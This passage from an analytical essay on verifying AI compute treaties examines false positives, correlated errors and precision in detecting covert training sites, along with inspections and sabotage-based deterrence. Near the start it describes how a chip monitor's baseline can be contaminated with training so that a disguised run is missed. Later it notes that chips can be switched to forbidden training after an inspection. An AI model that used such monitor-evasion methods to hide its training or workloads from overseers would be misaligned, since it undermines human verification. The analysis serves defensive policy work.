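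Kimpson also shows that few false alarms can be a bad sign. The monitor sets its alarm level from a recording of lawful work on the operator's own chips, and an operator can run some training during the recording. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 windows of lawful work, the alarm level rose so much that the monitor missed one disguised run completely. The monitor also flagged lawful work less often than before. Testing the monitor on undisguised training didn't expose the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of it.

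Besides counting a method's errors, analysts can make it more trustworthy by finding out what causes them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post, warns that an agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives" if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation, and recommends testing to find the typical false positives and their causes. Once analysts know why a certain kind of site sets off the method, they can correct for it without testing thousands of sites. In one of Kimpson's trials, the recording of lawful work left out idling, and the monitor was then in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice that at once and make a better recording.

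### Looking again every month

Analysts would search repeatedly. If a method has a false-positive rate of 1% and they apply it every month, a benign site has a chance of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, of being flagged at least once in a year, provided the errors are independent. Among 1,000 benign sites, about 114 would be flagged. The covert site would almost certainly be flagged too, but it would be one of about 115 flagged sites. Precision would fall from 8% to below 1%.

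Frequent measurements add to the false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a whole facility's electricity use. A large run alternates about once a second between computing and exchanging data, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The method has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute stretch, and a day has 288 such stretches. If the errors were independent and one alarm were enough to flag a site, about 94% of innocent sites would be flagged every day.

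They therefore judge a whole day's data together. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per run, and the method still catches at least 87% of runs that use the best disguise they found. With 1,000 monitored sites and one covert run, that would mean about one false flag a day and a daily precision of 47%.

This is among the best published results, but it comes entirely from simulated power data. The method also requires a trusted meter at the site, so it can't find hidden sites. It detects a rhythm in power use, but lawful training has the same rhythm and other loads can produce a similar one. A site permitted to train large models would set it off every day, so the method suits only sites whose operators have declared that they do no such training.

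Analysts could instead require several flags before acting. If errors were independent from month to month, an average of about 0.2 of the 1,000 benign sites would get three or more flags in a year, and a site with that many flags would have about an 83% chance of being covert.

However, errors usually aren't independent. A factory with unusual cooling units in March still has them in April, so a method that misclassifies it as a data center once will probably do so every month. If the method flags the same ten benign sites every month, requiring three flags removes none of them, and precision stays near 8%. Even if only half of the errors were permanent, five benign sites would pass the three-flag test along with the covert one, and precision would be 17%.

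Kimpson's single false alarm illustrates the problem on a scale of seconds. His monitor raises an alarm when it flags three out of five consecutive windows. If errors were independent and occurred at the idle rate of 0.1% per window, this rule would produce about 0.0003 false alarms in 8.8 hours. The monitor raised one while the chip was idle. Each window is five seconds long and starts one second after the previous one, so neighboring windows share most of their data, and a disturbance in one is likely to affect the next.

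Collecting three monthly flags also takes at least two months and often longer, by which time a 90-day run may be nearly over. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

### Two signs with one cause

Combining different signs has the same problem. A sign with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% multiplies the odds that a site is covert by 90. A second sign with the same rates multiplies them by 90 again only if its errors are independent of the first sign's. If it repeats half of the first sign's false flags, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8.

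The table shows the effect on a search of 1,000 benign sites and one covert site. The last column gives the combined evidence as a number of independent signs, on a logarithmic scale.

| Share of the first sign's false flags that the second repeats | False flags left | Precision | Equivalent independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 | 89% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 14% | 1.1 |
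| 100% | 10 | 7% | 1.0 |

Outward signs of a data center, such as power draw, cooling units and chip deliveries, probably belong near the bottom of this table because a lawful data center would explain all of them.

Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification, which range from security features in chips to interviews with staff, as "largely independent", by which they mainly mean that each layer could catch a violation the others miss. But false flags from different layers can share a cause. Two of the layers, network taps and power sensors, monitor the same chips, so an unusual but lawful workload could easily trigger both. A power anomaly and a report from an employee have much less in common, so that pair would belong nearer the top of the table.

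### Shortening the list

The calculations so far assume that every site is equally likely to be the covert one, which no intelligence agency would do. Suppose analysts have good reason to think there is an 80% chance that the covert site is among 100 particular sites out of 1,000. A flag on one of those 100 is then right 42% of the time, and a flag on any of the other 900 is right only 2% of the time.

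This gain depends on where the suspicion comes from. If analysts suspect a site because it uses a lot of power, a flag for high power use adds nothing. A cheater who can guess which countries and owners attract attention will choose others. Suspicion can also shape how people read an ambiguous sign. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

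Removing known sites from the list is a safer way to shorten it, at least in a search for hidden sites. Epoch AI's tracker lists roughly half of the 95 or so AI sites above 100 MW, and removing those would raise precision from 49% to about 65%. Above 10 MW, the tracker would remove at most 99 of about 400 AI sites, raising precision only from 18% to 23%. An official register could do much better, but it would also give a cheater a reason to hide the run in a registered site, since that site would no longer be on the list.

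### Cleared sites and new ones

Inspectors who have visited a flagged smelter don't need to visit it again the next month, so after an initial round of checks, the number of new sites should matter more than the total. With 1,000 sites growing by 20% a year, 200 new ones open in the first year and produce two false flags. If one of the year's new sites is covert, a flag is right 31% of the time, compared with 7% if analysts start again from the whole list of 1,200. The advantage shrinks as construction speeds up. In the fourth year, about 350 sites open and a flag is right 21% of the time.

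Permanent errors are less of a burden here because inspectors resolve each one only once. Ten sites that always look suspicious require ten visits, whereas ten independent errors a month would send inspectors to more than a hundred sites in a year.

How long a clearance lasts depends on how often a site changes. Smelters and older data centers may stay the same for years, but large AI sites don't. Epoch AI logged seven construction updates in 17 days. At that pace, its tracked sites would go through about 150 changes a year, or more than one per site on average, although some sites would account for several of them. A falling threshold also adds sites that nobody has cleared, even without new construction.

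An inspection that clears a data center gives little assurance about hidden workloads, because the operator can switch chips from serving users to forbidden training the day after the inspectors leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as ready to use today, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, draws a similar lesson from past arms control treaties, under which international inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency have relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. It recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main check on AI, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

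If chip tracking meant that governments had to search for hidden sites only at the start of an agreement, only growth in the number of data centers before that date would affect the search, provided the threshold stayed the same. In the example, governments that waited four years to sign would start with 21 false flags to resolve instead of 10.

### If covert sites multiply too

Precision falls in these examples partly because the number of covert sites stays at one. If that number also grew by 20% a year, the base rate would stay the same and precision would stay at about 8%. After four years, inspectors would still have twice as many flags to follow up. With two covert sites instead of one, the chance of missing at least one would also rise from 10% to 19%.

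The number of covert sites may grow somewhat. A lower threshold lets more governments and companies break the rules, and Arnold expects advanced AI development to spread across many laboratories and work sites, which would give intelligence agencies much more to watch. But the number of covert sites probably depends more on how many governments want to cheat than on how many data centers companies build for ordinary customers. The number of ordinary sites seems likely to grow faster, at least while a forbidden run still needs a large site.

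### Acting on an uncertain flag

The precision a government needs depends on what it plans to do about a flag. Arnold's essay criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy in which states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field) by threatening sabotage. He warns that a false positive could trigger sabotage and retaliation, while a false negative could leave a rival dominant.

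With ten false flags for every 0.9 true ones, attacking a flagged site makes sense only if missing a covert project would be more than roughly 11 times as bad as attacking an innocent site. After four years of growth, that threshold rises to about 23 times. These odds may not deter an attack. Arnold argues that when a government fears a rival is close to a breakthrough, the consequences of missing it become existential, and such a government might attack ten innocent data centers to stop one covert project.

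Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to escalate their responses gradually and to add verification measures such as location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make it easier to tell what rivals' data centers are doing, and gradual responses do improve precision. If a request for an explanation cleared nine out of ten innocent sites and wrongly cleared one covert site in ten, precision would rise from 8% to about 45% before anyone took a drastic step.

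That only works if operators can prove their innocence without unacceptable harm. Daley doubts that they always can, because the records that would clear a data center may also reveal how a laboratory trains its models or which sites do national security work. Outsiders cannot tell an operator who refuses for that reason from one hiding a forbidden run.
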